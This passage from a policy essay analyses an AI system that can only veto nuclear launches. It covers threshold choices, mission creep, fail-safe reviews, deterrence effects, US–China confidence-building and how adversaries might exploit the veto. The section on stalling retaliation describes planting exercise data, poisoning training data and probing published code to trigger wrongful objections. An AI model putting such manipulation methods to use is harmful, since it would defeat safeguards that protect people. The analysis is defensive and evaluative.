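Suppose engineers can choose between two settings:

- The lenient setting objects to 70% of false warnings and 1% of real attacks.
- The strict setting objects to 90% of false warnings and 5% of real attacks.

The best choice depends on (*F*/*R*) × (*M*/*N*) from the earlier formula, which multiplies the relative frequency of false warnings by the relative harm of mistaken launches. With the earlier values of *h* and *g*, the lenient setting is better than no veto if this product is more than about 0.64. The strict setting is better than the lenient one only if the product is more than 9.

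An engineer who chose the strict setting would therefore be making a judgment about the value of retaliation and the likelihood of war, even if it looked like a technical adjustment. The Fletcher Committee saw a similar problem in 1961. It recommended any measure that made the missiles safer without making them less usable, but said that nobody had yet answered the fundamental question of how to balance safety against usability. The designers of an AI veto would also have to choose some balance between them.

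Political leaders would do better to choose the balance and have engineers find the setting that best achieves it. They would also need to know about later changes. If the Minuteman locks were set to zeros, they did not work in the field as McNamara had instructed. A president who approved an automated veto could likewise be wrong about how it worked a few years later, especially if routine updates had changed how likely it was to block a launch.

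### How a restraint turns into something else

The enabling system began to gain a second purpose before it was installed. The committee's engineers realized that a switch for holding back individual missiles would also let commanders choose which ones to fire. They called this selective launch "an immediate by-product" of the safety system. It was also a selling point, because the Pentagon had asked for both more flexible targeting and better safety.

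The committee thought, reasonably, that the flexibility to fire a few missiles instead of a large group might help keep a nuclear war limited. But the same switches would have made both an accidental launch and a small deliberate one easier to control, and a leader might be more willing to order a small launch than a large one.

An AI veto system could expand in a similar way. To judge whether a warning is real, it might estimate how many missiles are coming, where they are heading and which forces are at risk. Those estimates could also be used to rank threats and draft a response. Each addition might seem sensible, and none would let the system launch anything. But if the same software recommended a strike and then did not block it, the lack of a veto would add little assurance, because the same mistake could cause both results.

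Designers could prevent this by keeping the veto separate from planning software and allowing it only to object and give reasons. The separation might be hard to preserve because commanders would have an incentive to combine tools that use the same data. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, writes in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI is already entering the wider nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support.

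A veto can also become a routine clearance step. At first, the system might alert officers only when it issues a veto. Later, a checklist might require them to confirm that it has examined the warning. If the procedures then treated a launch without that confirmation as irregular, officers would need the system's clearance to proceed, even though the software had not changed. A system failure would then block valid orders.

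Enabling a Minuteman missile has changed in roughly this way. The committee proposed it as a separate restraint on an automated weapon. Wiese quotes an officer who now compares it to cocking a gun, and launching to pulling the trigger. The step still prevents a launch without the code, but for the crews it is also the first step in carrying out an order. In Torges's terms, it protects the integrity of command but not its soundness, because the code comes with the order and so provides no separate check on whether the order is sound.

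### What a fail-safe review could verify

A nuclear fail-safe review is an independent examination of how a country's nuclear systems might allow accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. In December 2021 Congress required another, covering the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear systems. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* points out that a country can hold such a review without negotiating with anyone.

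Reviewers could check much of what matters about an AI veto without judging how intelligent it is. They could trace its connections to confirm that it cannot send a launch command, and disconnect it in an exercise to see whether the default matches official policy. They could also compare the threshold in use with the one political leaders approved, and examine every change since the last review. McNamara could have learned from a similar check that the code on the Minuteman locks was all zeros.

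Reviewers should examine the people around the system as closely as the equipment. They should ask whether the military has removed officers, shortened conferences or weakened other checks since installing the veto. They should also read the checklists to see whether launch now requires silence from the veto system, and find out whether anyone uses the same software to rank threats or plan strikes.

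*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Peter Hayes, 2026) describes how US Strategic Command quantifies the chance that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. Testers could measure this chance with and without the veto to see how much the veto reduces positive control. They would also need to measure how often the command system stops an order that rests on a false warning. Otherwise, a commander would see a figure only for the veto's drawback and would have a reason to weaken it.

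That second measure would be much less reliable because it would depend on simulated warnings. Williams argues that AI undermines several assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Reviewers might confirm that a veto has no path to the launch equipment but still not know how it would respond to an unfamiliar warning.

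The Fletcher Committee had a similar concern about much simpler machinery. When Minuteman's designers quoted extremely small probabilities of an accidental launch, the committee replied that the chance they had overlooked the worst kind of failure was much higher, so such small figures had "very little meaning". Its engineers recommended permanent "devil's advocate" teams to look for weaknesses. For an AI veto, such a team could invent false warnings that the developers had never seen, and try to persuade the system to reject real ones.

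The tests would need their own safeguards. The committee's engineers observed that major accidents had happened most often during tests and exercises, when people had removed one or more protections. The 1979 false warning, which came from test data, fits that pattern. Testers should therefore use a copy of the veto system that is not connected to the live network.

Reviews should also start early. The committee complained that the Air Force could have adopted all of its suggested safety features two or three years earlier, when engineers were still designing the missile. By 1961 the production schedule limited what they could change. If reviewers first saw an AI veto after the military had built its procedures around it, they might still be able to change a threshold, but they would find it much harder to separate the veto from planning software or bring back the officers it had replaced.

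## Could an adversary exploit the veto, or doubt the deterrent because of it?

An adversary could exploit any veto that can delay a launch past its deadline, and a single success might hold back hundreds of missiles. Whether this would weaken deterrence depends mostly on what the country could still retaliate with once the veto lapsed.

### Stalling retaliation

An attacker who wants to stop silo missiles from retaliating normally has to destroy them or cut off everyone who can order their launch. An attacker who could trigger a wrongful veto for a few minutes could instead keep the missiles in their silos until the attacking warheads arrived.

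An adversary could plant evidence of a fault. If the system objects whenever it finds exercise data on the live network, an intruder could put some there just before a real attack. An adversary could also corrupt the data the system learns from, a risk that Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) raise in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

An attacker might only need to make true data look doubtful. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, describes a "liar's dividend" for attackers who poison data, which can lead to paralysis or unintended escalation. Once people know that some data may be false, they have reason to doubt all of it. An attacker could therefore benefit just by hinting that it had tampered with the system. This could also happen to a country without a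 veto, but a veto turns doubt into a formal reason to stop a launch.

In the earlier illustration, the system vetoed 5% of valid launches by mistake. That figure no longer applies here, because an attacker can choose the moment and influence the data. If the attacker could trigger a veto half the time, the system would veto about 53% of valid launches, and the chance of valid retaliation would fall from 0.855 to about 0.43. Testing would not rule this out, because an attacker would look for a weakness the testers had missed.

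Getting into the system would be hard but not impossible. Wehsener and colleagues point to Stuxnet, a cyberattack that reached Iranian nuclear equipment with no internet connection, and to the 2020 SolarWinds hack as an example of the risk from insecure contractors. But an attacker would have to keep its access secret through years of updates, and could not rehearse on the live system without risking discovery. An officer might also override the veto. In Wehsener and colleagues' tabletop exercise, players had more confidence in human advice than in machine advice. Such distrust would make triggering the veto less useful to an attacker, but it would also make officers more likely to override a correct veto.

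### Why the answer for conventional weapons carries over poorly

Proponents of minimally-just AI, which can only abort a conventional strike, have considered a similar trick, in which an enemy paints a Red Cross on a military target. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, which the laws of war prohibit. Checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross could expose the deception, and the military could then watch for further attempts. They would also publish the code and data so that others could find and help fix weaknesses.

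Most of this depends on having time to learn from failures. If an enemy fakes a Red Cross emblem, it saves one target, and the other side can investigate before its next strike. The other side may not get that chance with a nuclear veto, because the enemy may need to trigger it successfully only once.

The legal argument is weaker too. Perfidy involves faking a protected status. The treaty article that prohibits it also allows ruses such as decoys and misinformation, so feeding false data to a warning system might well be lawful. The rule is also unlikely to deter a government prepared to start a nuclear war, and no equivalent of the Red Cross exists that could confirm within minutes whether an attack is real.

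Publishing the code would be much riskier. Outside experts could find weaknesses, but an attacker could test inputs on a private copy until one reliably caused an objection.

The scale of the loss also matters. Suppose deception works 5% of the time. Over 100 conventional strikes, an enemy would save about five targets. With a single veto at the command center, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 400 silo missiles launched in time. The average loss is 5% in both cases, but a military can absorb five failed strikes much more easily than the loss of its whole silo force.

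Galliott and Scholz argue that a humanitarian site would not attack a weapon's protective AI in self-defense, so a site that does so does not need the protection. This part of their answer also applies to a nuclear veto, since tampering with one would be evidence of hostility. A system that finds planted data should therefore report that someone may have interfered with it, not that the attack warning is false.

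That report could itself be dangerous. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a warning by American and Chinese experts that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The interference could also come from a third party that wanted the two to fight. That party would have the opposite aim of keeping the veto system from acting during a false warning.

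### Would an enemy be readier to strike?

A veto could make an enemy more or less likely to strike first. If the enemy thinks the veto can stall retaliation, striking first looks safer. But a veto also makes waiting look safer to an enemy that fears the other side will launch by mistake.

Consider a leader in a severe crisis who thinks nuclear war may be coming anyway. For simplicity, suppose the leader expects the same harm from a rival's retaliation as from a rival's first strike. In that case, striking first reduces the expected harm only if the rival is more likely to launch when left alone than to retaliate when attacked.

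The table shows the chance of retaliation, again with invented numbers. Without a veto, the rival launches its silo missiles in time in 90% of attacks. If they do not launch, its submarines retaliate later in 95% of cases. The attacker can trigger a veto half the time.

| The rival's forces | Chance of retaliation without a veto | Chance with a veto the attacker can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles only | 90% | 43% |
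| Silo missiles and submarines, with a veto that lapses | 99.5% | 97% |
| Silo missiles and submarines, with a veto that holds back both indefinitely | 99.5% | 47% |

Suppose the leader thinks the rival, left alone, has a 30% chance of launching deliberately and a 10% chance of launching by mistake. A veto that stops nine out of ten mistaken launches would reduce the total chance of a launch from 40% to 31%.

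The veto makes a first strike more tempting against a rival that has only silo missiles. Without the veto, such a rival is 50 percentage points more likely to launch if attacked than if left alone, and the veto shrinks this gap to 12 points. If the rival has submarines and a veto that lapses, the gap grows slightly, from about 60 points to 66, so a first strike becomes less tempting.

The calculation treats silo missiles and submarines as independent, although an attack that killed every possible commander could stop both. A first strike might also reduce the harm from retaliation, which would make striking first more attractive in every row. Even so, submarines seem to protect deterrence only if the veto cannot hold them back for long. A system that only delayed doubtful orders would meet this condition.

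A country without secure submarines might install a veto to prevent mistakes, then order launches sooner to make up for the delay. Su and colleagues argue that doubts about whether its forces could retaliate can push a state towards launching on warning. The country might also want an automatic backup like the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to a lower-level officer if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership.

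War games provide some evidence that people would exploit a known weakness in a rival's command system. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarizes a series of games that Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could use a cyber vulnerability in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. These figures alone do not show that the exploit caused the attacks, and players in a game do not face the real consequences of being wrong.

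### Experiments on the opposite design

Nobody seems to have tested how a veto affects a rival's beliefs. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the opposite, a threat to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Their reasoning comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing a launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat more believable in the same way. By this logic, a veto that a rival knows about might make the threat less believable, because the rival could expect the system to stop the launch.

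Their three experiments used the same story. In 2030, Russia invades Estonia, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. All participants first read a vague version of this warning, then an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the explicit threat, Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected such an attack.

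Members of the public each read only one of the explicit versions. The first group read that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The researchers dropped that sentence for the second group, which made it harder to find a difference. The British members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions, in random order and without that sentence.

| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line | Perceived chance of accidental use |
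|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the UK public, 2023 | About 12 points higher with automation | Lower (20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 11%) | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the UK public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Lower (support fell by about 9 points) | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

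Making the threat explicit often mattered more than automating it. In the first experiment, 35% of participants thought nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%.

The MPs' answers are the most relevant and puzzling. Automation made them less willing to cross the line but did not change how likely they thought nuclear use was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about a machine's behavior or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public. The difference in willingness was only 0.18 on a seven-point scale, so this result should not carry much weight.

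The experiments don't show that a veto would have the opposite effect and make nuclear threats less effective, because no participant read about a veto. They also concern a threat to use nuclear weapons first in a war over territory, whereas the main worry about a veto is that it might stop retaliation after a nuclear attack. Threats to retaliate are already much more credible, so automation might change people's beliefs about them less. The participants were also deciding whether to defy a threat, not whether to launch a first strike.

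The results suggest some caution about the calming effect of a veto. If MPs do not think automated launch makes accidents much more likely, they may not think an automated veto makes them much less likely. Participants also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed that Russia had issued the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would rarely know this much about a rival's veto.

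Researchers could easily add a veto to the experiment. They could tell some officials that a rival's launch system includes an automated check, vary whether the rival has submarines at sea, and ask the officials how likely they think retaliation and a mistaken launch would be.

The steering-wheel argument applies best to threats of first use, including American promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons. A veto triggered whenever the sensors showed no attack would apply to every first-use order, and allies might reasonably worry. A veto that checked only orders given in response to an attack warning would not affect these threats.

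### Adopting vetoes together

A country that installs a veto protects its rivals as well as itself. An American veto would make a mistaken strike on Russia less likely, along with the Russian retaliation that would follow. If the two countries each account for half of the earlier median estimate of 0.009 mistaken launches a year, the illustrative veto would reduce the total to about 0.005 even if only one country installed it. Each country therefore has a reason to want the other to install a veto, but would benefit from its own even if the other had none.

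Formal arms control is not a promising way to arrange this. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In a proposal that year, Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, sees more potential in agreements about AI. This is partly because some of the standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already public, and an agreement can refer to these more easily than to classified programs.

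The latest talks between the United States and China have produced general principles. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the dialogue had begun by November 11. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19.

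According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major military operation should begin without a human (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A veto-only system meets the second condition because it never begins an operation. The first could rule out a block that nobody can override. But this is one official's summary, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

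Writing before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and the incident channel have no enforcement or verification. She treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Vetoes would fit this format better than they would a treaty. Each government could declare that its system cannot order a launch, that a person can override it, and that it has passed certain kinds of test.

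China and the United States would first have to agree on what "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) covers. Su and colleagues explain that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical systems, while in the United States it also includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and decision-making. A promise about AI in NC3 could therefore cover a warning center in the United States but not one in China.

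Governments could also share information that would help both sides' systems. Advance notice of missile tests, such as the one China held in the Pacific in July 2026, would let a veto system check whether a detected launch matched an announced one. An attacker could abuse this by announcing a test and then attacking, so the system should accept a notice only if the number and paths of the missiles match it.

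The incident hotline has the same weakness. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI among the experts' proposals. Such a hotline could prevent a war after a real accident, but an attacker could also use it to claim that an AI had caused a deliberate launch and ask the other side to wait. Officers should treat such a call as a reason to look for more evidence, but not as evidence that the launch was an accident.

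### Proof that would not help an attacker

A country can easily declare that it has a veto even if it doesn't, so rivals have little reason to believe the declaration. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has a working veto. If every country with one would announce it, and 80% of countries without one would too, the announcement should raise the rival's estimate only to about 56%.

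Better evidence would require letting inspectors examine the code and its connections, and letting them return after every update. But they might also learn which inputs make the system object and how long the objection lasts, the information an attacker would most want.

Some checks would expose less. Two governments could together write a set of test warnings, some depicting attacks and others false alarms, and each run them on a separate copy of its system, sharing only overall scores. This would show that a country had built a system that could tell the two apart in the test, but not that it had installed the same software at its command center. A government could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its code, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code. Inspectors could later confirm that a copy matched the fingerprint, but not that the command center was running that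 copy.

Rivals can observe some physical measures much more easily than an automated veto. If a country removed warheads from some of its silo missiles and let inspectors look, a rival would have better evidence that those missiles could not launch by mistake. A government that mainly wants to reassure its rivals would probably do better with steps like these than with a veto it cannot show them.

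An unverified veto should also do limited damage to deterrence. An enemy unsure whether the system existed, or whether it could trigger the veto, would take an enormous risk by relying on it in a first strike. An enemy that has secretly gained access to the system and knows much more about it than its owner has announced is a more serious danger. Keeping the veto secret would not prevent this, but making every objection lapse quickly would limit what the enemy could gain.
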